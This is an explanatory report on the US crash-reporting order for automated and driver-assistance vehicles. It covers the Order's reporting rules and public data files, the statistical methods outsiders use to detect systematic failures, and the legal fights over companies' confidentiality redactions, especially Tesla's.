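# Making Mandatory AI Incident Data Analyzable by Parties Outside the Developer

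## What does the Standing General Order collect and publish?

Mandatory incident reporting requires companies to tell a public authority when their technology is involved in harm. Governments have begun to require this of AI developers. Journalists, researchers and others outside the authority can find patterns of failure in the reports only if they can count, compare and check them. The longest-running large test of such a system concerns cars.

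In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (the Order), which requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. NHTSA has since amended the Order three times, and it posts the reports online with some redactions. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, called the Order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

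### Driver assistance and automated driving

The Order uses definitions from the standards body SAE, which grades driving automation on a six-step scale from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can control both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged the whole time.

At Levels 3 and 4, the system does all of the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, times of day and other conditions the company designed it for. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready as long as the vehicle stays within its ODD. A Level 5 system would have no such limits. The Order groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems (ADS), the category that includes robotaxis.

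NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, classifies a prototype as an ADS vehicle if the finished system is meant to do all of the driving, even if a company employee is at the wheel during testing. It does not require reports on Level 1 systems.

### Why NHTSA wrote a new order

In 2021, NHTSA already had early warning regulations that required some manufacturers to report deaths and injuries quarterly. *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA's justification for the White House budget office, explains why those reports were of little use here. They did not identify vehicles with ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. A manufacturer had to report a death only if somebody outside the company had already made a claim or alleged a defect. Low-volume manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and companies that operated automated vehicles without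 manufacturing them generally did not have to report anything. Quarterly reports also arrived too late for NHTSA to send investigators while the evidence was fresh.

NHTSA also had reasons to expect new kinds of failure. For ADS, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) named the sensors, the software that decides how the vehicle responds, and the over-the-air updates that companies send to vehicles already on the road. For Level 2 systems, NHTSA was concerned about the unusual division of work between car and driver. A driver who relies on the system too much may create a foreseeable risk, and NHTSA cited a 1975 appeals court ruling about pickup trucks that foreseeable misuse can support the finding of a safety defect.

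The Order's legal basis is a clause in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that allows NHTSA to "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". This route is quick, even though the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, must approve most federal demands for information from the public. NHTSA (2021) asked for emergency approval on June 29, the day it issued the Order, and received a six-month approval the next day.

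The trade-off for speed is that the Order binds only the companies on its service list. The list includes carmakers such as Ford and BMW, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and robotaxi developers such as Pony.ai. Private car owners and independent dealers have no duties under the Order. A reporting entity (the Order's term for a company on the list) that files late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

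### What a company must report

A company must report a crash if it happened on a publicly accessible US road, the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through its end, the crash met a threshold of harm, and the company has notice of it.

A "crash" is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if it brakes hard and two cars collide behind it, it counts as involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed. Since 2023, "engaged" has included attempts to switch the system on that the system rejected or had not yet completed.

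NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that the 30-second window allows for the handoff between system and driver and for confusion about which of them is driving. Without it, the data would omit any crash in which the system gave up control a moment before impact.

"Notice" means information from any source and in any form, such as vehicle data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit, or a news story. The company must report whether or not it has verified the information or agrees with it. NHTSA therefore gets reports early, but a first report may contain an allegation that later turns out to be wrong, or have several fields marked unknown.

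The reporting deadline depends on the harm. A company has five calendar days from notice of a crash to report it if anyone died or went to a hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. Vulnerable road users are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and anyone else who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. For ADS vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies to a tow-away. The deadline is the same whichever vehicle the air bag or the injured person was in.

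Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, by the fifteenth of the following month. A crash always qualifies if the company expects property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it qualifies only if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. As NHTSA intended, this excludes cases such as another car tapping the bumper of a robotaxi stopped at a red light. Level 2 driver assistance has no monthly report, so Level 2 crashes that cause only property damage are not reported.

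After a five-day report, the company owes an update only if it receives materially new or different information about nine listed items:

- the vehicle identification number (VIN)
- whether the system was engaged
- the source of the notice
- the highest injury severity alleged
- damage to the automated vehicle
- that vehicle's movement before the crash
- air bag deployment in any vehicle
- what data are available
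- the narrative, the company's free-text account of the crash

The duty to update does not cover monthly reports, and the company does not have to look for details it lacked on the day it filed.

Earlier versions required more reporting, on shorter deadlines. The August 2021 amendment only moved the form to a new website, so both 2021 versions have the same criteria. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) introduced the five-day track for some serious crashes.

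| | 2021 | From May 15, 2023 | From June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Death, hospital transport, tow-away, air bag, or any involvement of a vulnerable road user | Same | Same, but a vehicle must strike the vulnerable road user, and a tow-away counts only for ADS |
| Deadline | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten; five days if only a tow-away or air bag | Five days |
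| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Monthly, if they pass the property-damage filter |
| Later updates | Any material new information | Any material new information | Nine listed items, five-day reports only |
| Two reporting entities, one crash | Both report | Both report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |
| Month with nothing to report | Company files a confirmation | Company files a confirmation | No filing |

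NHTSA justified the 2025 cuts by how it uses the reports itself. It said the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call on weekends and holidays, though the agency often began its follow-up several days later. Most companies also called or wrote about the most serious crashes before filing the form. Duplicate reports added little for investigators and sometimes confused staff, who could not immediately tell that they already knew about the crash. These reasons are reasonable for an agency that can contact companies directly, but for everyone else the amendment means fewer reportable crashes and no monthly confirmation that a company that filed no reports had none to file.

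### The public files

NHTSA released the first data a year after the Order and promised monthly updates, Traffic Technology Today reported at the time. The current files are on NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, in CSV format, which any spreadsheet program can open. One file covers ADS and another covers Level 2 driver assistance. A third, labelled "Other", holds the incidents for which the company did not report which type of system was engaged, so anyone who downloads only the two main files will miss some crashes.

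Most of the fields come straight from the company's form. They cover:

- the reporting entity, and the make, model and model year of the vehicle
- the month and year of the incident
- surface conditions, such as the type of roadway
- the crash scene, such as what the vehicle collided with
- follow-up, such as whether a law enforcement agency investigated
- the narrative

NHTSA publishes these entries as the companies submitted them, except for redactions. It removes personal information, including the day of the crash and the last six characters of the VIN. Companies may also ask it to withhold the automation version, the ODD answer and the narrative as confidential business information.

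The agency adds five fields of its own, which anyone counting crashes has to understand. Each report gets a Report ID, and an update keeps that ID but gets a new Report Version. The Report Submission Date is the day the company first submitted the report. Same Incident ID links reports about the same crash, and Same Vehicle ID links crashes involving the same vehicle.

Suppose a robotaxi operator reports a crash and later files two updates, while the company that built the driving software files its own report because it has different information. The data then contain four report versions and two Report IDs for one incident. To count the crash once, a user can keep the latest version of each report and then merge those that share a Same Incident ID. But NHTSA warns that if a company enters the VIN wrongly or leaves it out, the linking fields may be missing, inaccurate or different between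 versions of the same report. The user may then count one crash twice.

The files are also split by date. Reports from before June 16, 2025 are in an archive and use an older, longer form, while later reports use a shorter one. NHTSA changed how it classifies crashes at the same point. Its charts of ADS crashes used to rely on a field for whether the vehicle was equipped with ADS, and they now use the type of system that was engaged. Under the earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes entered a Level 2 system as ADS or the reverse, and NHTSA was still working with them in 2026 to correct the entries. A trend line that crosses June 2025 will therefore mix changes on the road with changes in what companies must report and how NHTSA classifies it.

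### How many reports, and at what cost

The Order named 106 companies in May 2026. NHTSA expects that number to average 110 over the next three years, with 9,574 filings a year in total. Of these, 3,704 would be first reports of Level 2 crashes, 2,810 would be five-day reports of ADS crashes, 2,615 would be monthly reports of less serious ADS crashes, and 445 would be updates. NHTSA found the Level 2 figure consistent with the reports it had received under the 2025 rules. That figure averages 86 reports for each of 43 companies, but the agency expects some companies to file many more than others.

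NHTSA estimates that a report takes about two hours: one for an engineer and twenty minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. In its supporting statement, NHTSA puts the labor cost at roughly $250 per report and $2.4 million a year for the whole industry. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, and others raised problems with the burden estimates. NHTSA conceded that some incidents take longer but stood by the average. The sum is small for an industry of this size, which is relevant when the agency turns down an extra field because of the burden.

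### What NHTSA wants the data for

NHTSA calls the Order "an early-warning mechanism to help NHTSA oversee safety defects". Staff read the reports to decide which crashes to examine further. They can then inspect the vehicle and the site, demand more information from the company, open a defect investigation or seek a recall. In its supporting statement, the agency says the data may also show common patterns in crashes, or systematic problems with specific vehicles or systems.

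NHTSA wrote in May 2026 that the Order is not currently a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and it warns users on its web page to be cautious when comparing companies. A company whose cars transmit data to it after every crash will know of more crashes, and so report more, than one that relies on customer complaints. NHTSA also declines to collect mileage, so the files contain no measure of exposure, and a company's large count may simply reflect a large fleet.

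Commenters on the 2026 renewal urged NHTSA to add mileage, finer ODD categories, details of traffic signals and congestion, near misses, and independent verification. NHTSA refused all of these for now. Its usual reasons were that the addition would burden companies too much and that it could request the information later if a crash looked suspicious.

NHTSA can work from a brief report because it has the power to demand more information, which explains much about what the data include. Researchers without that power are limited to what the form collects. When commenters asked for a database better suited to research, like NHTSA's other crash databases, the agency replied that research is not the Order's primary goal, though it would consider ways to present the data that help the public. Public access was still part of the plan from the start, and NHTSA's June 2021 announcement listed greater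 transparency as an aim alongside safety.

### Where the Order stands in December 2026

The third amendment dates from April 24, 2025 and runs for three years, so the Order lasts until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes it again. OMB approves the paperwork separately, and its last three-year approval dates from March 6, 2023. NHTSA asked for comments on a renewal in March 2026, received fourteen, four of them from one person, and kept the Order as it was. On May 26, 2026, it gave notice that the renewal request was going to OMB and allowed another 30 days for comment.

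That notice calls the request a "reinstatement" of a previously approved collection, the usual term when an approval has expired, but the supporting statement for the same request describes extending a current one. The difference could matter because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to respond to a federal collection of information that lacks a valid OMB control number. Publication did continue past March, with files that cover reports up to May 15, 2026.

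NHTSA also plans to turn the Order into a regulation, which the government's rulemaking agenda lists as RIN 2127-AM63. A regulation would not need reissuing every three years, and a proposal could give the public a chance to argue about the Order's nature and scope, which NHTSA did not revisit in the renewal. The plan has been delayed before. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, an undated law-firm alert from when the Order was still due to expire in April 2026, told clients to expect a proposal that November. In May 2026, NHTSA still described the rule as planned. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether OMB has approved the reinstatement or NHTSA has published a proposed rule.

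## What must incident data contain before a systematic failure shows up?

A systematic failure is a fault that recurs under similar conditions because of a system's design, training or operation. A single crash report seldom reveals one. Someone has to notice that a certain kind of crash happens more often than it should, say under one software version or at one type of junction, and then rule out duller explanations such as a bigger fleet. An analyst outside the company needs six things to do this:

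1. One record per incident, with duplicate reports merged and later corrections included.
2. Exposure, the amount of use that produced the incidents, measured over the same period and in the same places.
3. The system version that was running.
4. The circumstances, in enough detail to group similar incidents, including whether the system or a human was in control.
5. The outcome on a fixed scale, so that "minor injury" means the same thing in every report.
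6. Known completeness, meaning an estimate of what share of the incidents that belong in the data are actually there.

In its April 2026 comments to NHTSA, IIHS proposed judging data quality by whether a researcher can download the latest file, run a program and see usable results. It considered this impossible with the Order's files because they contain many duplicates and many very minor events. It asked for one up-to-date record per crash, monthly mileage by location, standard codes for crash type and injury, and the level of automation in use immediately before impact. A researcher looking for a fault introduced by a particular software update also needs software versions and estimates of missing crashes. IIHS did not specifically request either, perhaps because its own study compares automated vehicles with human drivers.

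### Two versions and 42 crashes

The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Take an invented case in which two versions of some driving software, A and B, each drive 10 million miles. A has 12 crashes and B has 30, so their rates are 1.2 and 3.0 per million miles. The rate ratio (RR) is one rate divided by the other. With *a* and *b* as the two crash counts:

RR = (*b* ÷ miles driven by B) ÷ (*a* ÷ miles driven by A)

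Here it is 2.5. Counts this small vary a lot by luck, so the ratio needs an interval around it. An approximate 95% interval is:

exp(ln RR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

If crashes happen independently, the variance of a count is about equal to its mean, and the variance of its logarithm is about one divided by the count. The variances of the two log counts add, and 1.96 standard errors on either side cover 95% of a normal distribution. The miles do not appear under the square root because the formula treats them as exactly known.

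For 12 and 30 crashes, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.9. It excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Detecting a smaller difference takes much more data. For a ratio of 1.5, the interval doesn't exclude 1 until there are about 40 crashes for one version and 60 for the other. At A's crash rate, each version would have to drive 33 million miles to reach those counts.

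The next table shows what happens to B's signal as the data get worse.

| Change to the data | Crashes counted (A, B) | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 30 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 4.9 |
| Every A crash appears twice | 24, 30 | 1.25 | 0.73 to 2.1 |
| Version hidden | 42 in total | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mileage removed | 12, 30 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Half of all reports lost at random | 6, 15 | 2.5 | 0.97 to 6.4 |
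| 60% of B's reports lost | 12, 12 | 1.0 | 0.45 to 2.2 |
| 60% of B's reports lost, and the analyst knows it | 12, 12 (corrected to 30) | 2.5 | 1.1 to 5.6 |

Duplicate reports cause errors even when they affect both versions equally. The ratio stays at 2.5, but the formula now uses 24 and 60 crashes and gives an interval of 1.6 to 4.0. That interval is too narrow because it treats repeat reports of the same crash as separate crashes.

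If the version is hidden, the data show only 42 crashes in 20 million miles, or 2.1 per million, with nothing to compare that rate with. Version names also have to be consistent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, covers 648 Waymo crashes in four cities under three software versions, and it first had to standardize different spellings of the version names. The study estimated mileage from Waymo's published milestones and split it among the cities by each city's share of the cumulative total. This method assigns too few miles to a city where service grew late, so that city's crash rate looks too high.

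Without mileage, 12 crashes for A and 30 for B could mean that B is 2.5 times as dangerous, but they could equally mean that B is just as safe and drove 25 million miles. The Order's files lack mileage, so researchers have to rely on the crash rates that companies choose to publish, as Goodall points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (2024). In January 2023 Tesla revised its past rates after finding double-counted events, crashes in which no air bag or other active restraint had deployed, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. The revisions changed Autopilot's quarterly crash rates by between −10.8% and +12.7%. Outsiders had neither the crash counts nor the mileage, so they could not check the old rates or the new ones.

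Mileage data can be fairly coarse and still be useful. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data, collected odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), mileage estimates between two readings were generally off by less than 500 miles, even when the readings were two years apart. PARTS concluded that annual or monthly totals per vehicle are enough for some kinds of safety analysis.

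But an odometer total does not separate night driving from day driving. Suppose both versions crash once per million miles by day and five times per million miles at night. If A does 5% of its driving at night and B does half, the expected counts are exactly 12 and 30. The whole difference then comes from when the cars drove, and version B has no fault.

A real fault can also disappear in a total. Say each version has 10 crashes on dry roads, but in the rain A has 2 and B has 12, over equal mileage. The overall counts of 12 and 22 give an interval of 0.91 to 3.7, which includes 1. The rain crashes alone give 1.3 to 27. (The formula is rough for a count as low as 2, and anyone who slices the data in enough ways will find some difference by luck.)

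The outcome scale determines what counts as an incident. If version A's operator reports every scrape while version B's reports only more serious crashes, 18 extra scrapes would raise A's count to 30, the same as B's. US police grade injuries on the KABCO scale: K for fatal, A for serious, B for minor to moderate, C for possible and O for none. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses these grades but warns that they may not match the patient's actual outcome because police officers, not doctors, assign them. Still, a shared scale lets an analyst apply the same cut-off to both versions.

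The last three rows of the table concern completeness. Random loss widens the interval but does not change the ratio. Selective loss does change the ratio, and an analyst could not detect this from the remaining 24 reports. Selective loss could easily happen if B ran in cars that do not transmit crash data to their maker. An analyst who knows that only 40% of B's crashes are in the file can divide B's 12 reports by 0.4 to recover the original count of 30. The interval remains wider than the original because the correction does not restore the lost reports, and it would be wider still if the 40% were an estimate.

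### Methods that need no mileage

Where nobody publishes mileage, an analyst can still compare crashes with other crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, does this with the Order's files and a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang asks what type of crash it was, given that a crash happened, and compares the mix for automated vehicles with the mix for human drivers. This works for every operator that files reports. The link between shares and rates is:

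ratio of shares for one crash type = rate ratio for that type ÷ rate ratio for all crashes

To see what this can and cannot pick up, suppose that B's 18 extra crashes all happened during left turns.

| | Left-turn crashes | Other crashes | Left-turn share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Version B | 21 | 9 | 70% |

B's left-turn share is 2.8 times A's, which is the left-turn rate ratio of 7 divided by the overall ratio of 2.5. This correctly points an investigator to left turns. However, the share of other crashes falls from 75% for A to 30% for B, which makes B look better on those crashes even though both have the same number per mile. If B's rate of every type of crash were 2.5 times A's, the two mixes would be identical and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

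However, the method still works under the selective loss that made the rate ratio unreliable. If 60% of B's reports went missing regardless of crash type, about 70% of the remaining reports would still be left turns. The method fails when the loss depends on crash type or when the two sides have different reporting thresholds. The Order covers many crashes too minor for a police report, so Jang accepts a difference only if it holds under several definitions of a police-reportable crash.

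Quasi-induced exposure estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. The more a car is on the road, the more often other drivers will hit it. According to *Quasi Induced Exposure Revisited*, the method dates from the late 1960s and treats the "innocent victims" in two-vehicle crashes as a random sample of the drivers and vehicles on the road. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* describes one common measure, a group's share of at-fault drivers divided by its share of not-at-fault drivers. A group that makes up 20% of at-fault drivers and 10% of not-at-fault drivers has a ratio of 2.

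PARTS avoids judging fault by counting two types of crash. One is the type that the system should prevent, such as running into the car in front for automatic emergency braking. The other is a control crash that the system should not affect, for which PARTS uses being struck from behind. It then calculates:

odds ratio = (relevant ÷ control crashes, with the system) ÷ (relevant ÷ control crashes, without it)

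An odds ratio of 0.5 means a 50% reduction. PARTS could check quasi-induced exposure because it also had mileage for some vehicles. Automatic braking reduced striking crashes by an estimated 50% per mile and 48% with quasi-induced exposure. Lane-keeping systems reduced crashes in which cars left the road by an estimated 13% per mile and 15% with quasi-induced exposure, but the per-mile interval ran from −25% to 40%, so this agreement is weak evidence for the method.

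The same study tested whether automatic braking affected the control crash, and found that cars with it were struck from behind 6% less often per mile, with an interval of 1% to 10%. Fewer control crashes make the system look less effective than it is, so a true 50% reduction would appear as about 47%. When PARTS modelled vehicles individually instead of in groups, the interval widened to between −3% and 14%. One likely reason is that vehicles differ in risk in ways the model left out. The simple formula for the rate ratio also ignores these differences.

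For automatic braking, the assumption holds up fairly well. It is riskier for a car that does all of the driving, because its driving style may affect how often other cars hit it. Suppose half of each version's crashes are hits from behind by another car, so that A strikes 6 cars and is hit 6 times, while B strikes 15 and is hit 15 times. The odds ratio is 1, and an analyst would conclude that B had simply driven more. Jang raised this problem, using abrupt braking as the example, and found no sign of it when checking how often the cars were stationary at impact. That check offers limited reassurance, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when the one behind hits it.

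Drug safety has lived with missing exposure for decades. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, but as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, the reports contain nothing about people who took the drug and had no event, so they cannot yield a risk. Analysts use disproportionality analysis instead. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe two common measures:

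- The reporting odds ratio divides a drug's reports of one event by its reports of all other events, and then divides the result by the same figure for all other drugs.
- The proportional reporting ratio compares the event's share of all reports for the drug with its share for all other drugs.

If version B is the drug and a left-turn crash is the side effect, the reporting odds ratio is (21 ÷ 9) ÷ (3 ÷ 9) = 7, and the proportional reporting ratio is the 2.8 from before. The interval for the odds ratio has the same form as the one for the rate ratio, with four counts under the square root instead of two, and here it runs from 1.5 to 32. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of a cancer treatment, uses the same formula. A common threshold for a signal is at least three reports and a lower limit above 1, so the left-turn crashes would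 count as a signal.

This is the same arithmetic as the odds ratio in quasi-induced exposure, but with a less carefully chosen denominator. PARTS used a type of crash that the system should not affect as its control, whereas disproportionality analysis uses everything else in the database. The result of 7 matches the true rate ratio only because the invented versions have equal rates of other crashes.

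The known biases also enter through the denominator. Many reports of one well-known side effect can mask a rarer one. Reporting can rise after a regulator's warning, and *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds media coverage and legal cases as causes. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat disproportionality as a first screen that will produce false alarms, and specialists must then read the individual reports, including the narratives. They advise against using it to compare the safety of drugs, because that would require equal overall reporting rates and no differences in what people report.

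### Searching for a defect and ranking companies

The same advice applies to the Order, whose reports NHTSA uses to look for defects but not to score companies. Twelve reports of cars turning left into oncoming traffic are a good reason to inspect the software, however many miles the cars drove and however many similar crashes went unreported. A wrong suspicion leads only to an investigation that finds nothing.

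A ranking also depends on the crashes that are absent from the data. Calling A safer than B because A has fewer reported crashes assumes that the difference is not due to poor reporting or easier roads.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat this as a general problem of measurement validity, which is whether a measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it. They describe five mismatches between data and claim:

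- Construct: a crash count is not the same thing as safety.
- Exposure: the count has no suitable denominator.
- Domain: the systems operated under different conditions, or the claim reaches beyond those conditions.
- Capture: companies differ in what they detect, record and classify.
- Governance: the party that controls the evidence has an interest in the result.

Better fields can fix much of this, but not the governance mismatch. Data that meet all six requirements could still mislead if only the operator can see them and it also chooses which human drivers to use for comparison. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods, independent replication, outside audits and controlled access to the data. They do not want to exclude operators, which often hold the only detailed logs and mileage data.

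Lin and colleagues mainly propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator first states the claim and then specifies the outcome, exposure, conditions, data collection and access that would support it. They present no new data, and they acknowledge that the contract is conceptual and that its use outside driving needs more study. The order of steps still seems right, because some of the six requirements are much harder to meet late. A regulator can merge duplicate reports years later, but may never be able to recover which version was running, or how much and where people used it, if nobody recorded this at the time.

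## What do companies redact, and on what legal ground?

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information (CBI): the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its ODD. An analyst who suspects a particular software version needs the first two to know which version each car was running and what happened in each crash. NHTSA also removes personal information from every company's reports, including details of where the crash happened.

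### What an outsider loses

If the software version is redacted, nobody outside the company can compare crashes before and after an update. The model and model year stay public, but they are a poor substitute because a car's software can change overnight while both stay the same.

If the ODD answer shows that the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the system may have failed at something the company designed it to do. If the vehicle was outside that domain, an investigator would ask why the system was running there and whether the software should have refused to switch on.

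The narrative contains details that the form's coded fields don't cover. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives an example from Dallas in September 2026. According to the coded fields, a Tesla robotaxi hit an "other fixed object" and caused a minor injury with hospitalization. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders alleged they had sought medical care. An analyst with only the codes might have looked for a fault in how the car detects obstacles.

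When commenters in 2026 asked NHTSA to add fields for traffic signals and congestion, the agency replied that companies could include any relevant details in the narrative. The public can't see those details if the company redacts the narrative.

Redaction removes the most useful information when the coded fields raise an obvious question. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. The system might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there or stopped because the driver did not respond to warnings, or the car might already have been in another collision. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

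Removing personal information also makes the data harder to analyze. NHTSA withholds the street address, zip code, latitude and longitude, and the narratives may also omit road names. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether five crashes in one city happened at the same junction. The reports still give the city, month, type of roadway and speed before the crash, which journalists have used to match some redacted reports to known crashes.

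### From claim to redaction

NHTSA's regulation on confidential business information, 49 CFR Part 512, sets the general procedure. NHTSA spells out in an appendix to the Order how it works for crash reports:

1. The company ticks a "CBI" box beside each field it wants to withhold. The reporting website then puts brackets around the version or the ODD answer automatically. In the narrative, the company has to bracket the specific words itself.
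2. The company emails a separate request to NHTSA's Chief Counsel, with its reasons, a signed certificate, a full copy of the report and a redacted one. One request can cover all the reports it files at the same time.
3. NHTSA publishes the report with a redaction notice in place of the bracketed text.
4. The Chief Counsel decides whether the information is confidential.

A claim is not valid without the email. NHTSA warns companies that requesting confidentiality does not guarantee it, and tells them to keep their claims narrow.

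However, NHTSA publishes the files without waiting for the Chief Counsel to rule on a company's claim of confidential business information (CBI). In May 2026, it described the public files as having redactions for information "claimed to be CBI". So NHTSA redacts the text covered by a properly filed claim from the start, and the text stays hidden unless the Chief Counsel rejects the claim.

The Chief Counsel can take a long time to decide a confidentiality claim. If someone has requested the information under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the regulation gives NHTSA 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances. Greenspan, who had requested records of NHTSA's oversight of Tesla, argued in court that a claim expires if NHTSA misses this deadline. *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, reports that the judge disagreed in September 2025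 because the regulation keeps the information confidential until the Chief Counsel decides, however late. Greenspan also complained that NHTSA often granted overdue claims the day before it had to hand over documents. The judge replied that delay alone is not evidence of bad faith.

This default favors the company, which gets the redaction by filing a form and a letter. An outsider who wants to challenge the redaction has to request the records and may then have to sue.

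### The legal test for confidentiality

Three sources of law determine whether a claim should succeed.

The first is 49 U.S.C. 30167, a section of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that restricts NHTSA's disclosure of confidential business information it collects under the Act. One exception allows disclosure when the Secretary of Transportation decides that it is necessary to carry out the Act's purpose of reducing traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause.

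The second is FOIA, which gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. Since 2016, an agency that withholds records under Exemption 4 must generally also show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure.

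The third is the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which defines "confidential". A South Dakota newspaper had asked for the amounts that individual stores received through the food stamp program. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when two conditions are met:

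- its owner customarily and actually keeps it private
- the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy

The Court left open whether the second condition is always necessary.

Citing *Argus Leader*, NHTSA tells companies in the Order that it intends to publish their answers for every field except the three, and that it "is providing no assurance to you to the contrary". A company that wanted to hide the month of a crash or the severity of an injury would therefore have trouble meeting the second condition. NHTSA justifies publishing these answers on the ground that police forces and its own crash databases already make this kind of information public.

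That reasoning could also apply to much of a typical narrative. A police report describes how a crash happened too, although it may lack what the company knows from the car's data. NHTSA treated the whole narrative as potentially confidential and left companies to separate the description of the crash from details about the technology.

### The Washington Post's case

The Washington Post tested these rules most directly when it sued NHTSA under FOIA. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, the newspaper argued that NHTSA "withholds critical details" about the technology in use and the circumstances and locations of crashes. Tesla asked the court to keep the data private.

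A federal judge in Washington, D.C. ruled on March 25, 2026. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of public-records rulings, summarizes the result, which differed by type of information:

| Information | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Tesla's system versions | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's ODD answers | NHTSA has not justified withholding them |
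| Other manufacturers' information | NHTSA has not justified withholding it |
| Crash locations | Undecided until the court knows more about the privacy interests |

The Post argued that Tesla's drivers can already see data about their own cars on the touchscreen or in a phone app. The judge held that this does not make the data public when Tesla gives it to the government in bulk. Other carmakers' practices were not decisive either, because the test is how "the particular party customarily treats the information". A company can therefore keep a narrative confidential even if every competitor publishes theirs.

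NHTSA's past decisions also counted in Tesla's favor. FOIA Advisor reports that the agency had "routinely" granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, with few exceptions, and that the judge found Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this. Each request that NHTSA grants without much resistance therefore strengthens the company's argument for the next one.

NHTSA was less successful in defending redactions when it had little evidence from the company. To justify redacting other manufacturers' information, it cited their confidentiality requests and its own earlier decisions, but the judge found this insufficient. For Tesla's versions and narratives, Tesla's own submission supplied the missing evidence.

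The argument for withholding the ODD answers failed because NHTSA had not shown that releasing them would cause harm. *Argus Leader* removed competitive harm from the definition of "confidential", but the foreseeable-harm rule restores a similar requirement, and the judge asked for "genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests". Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), a legal news report, confirms that the court accepted competitive harm for versions and narratives but could not conclude that NHTSA had shown it for the ODD answers. The facts remained in dispute, so this was not a final win for the Post.

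The judge was skeptical about withholding crash locations. FOIA's Exemption 6 protects personal privacy, but the spreadsheet does not by itself identify anyone, and the judge described the privacy interests as "at most, barely greater than *de minimis*". If the Post wins on this point, outsiders could much more easily group crashes by junction and match them with police records. The March ruling is the latest reported decision in the case.

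### Who redacts, and how much

In practice, the dispute is mostly about Tesla. Lambert (2026) counted the redactions in the Level 2 reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an article for the electric vehicle news site Electrek. Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its narratives, as well as the version and the ODD answer on virtually all its reports. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted essentially none of their narratives. Anyone can repeat the count with NHTSA's public files, which matters because some of Tesla's supporters accuse Electrek of bias.

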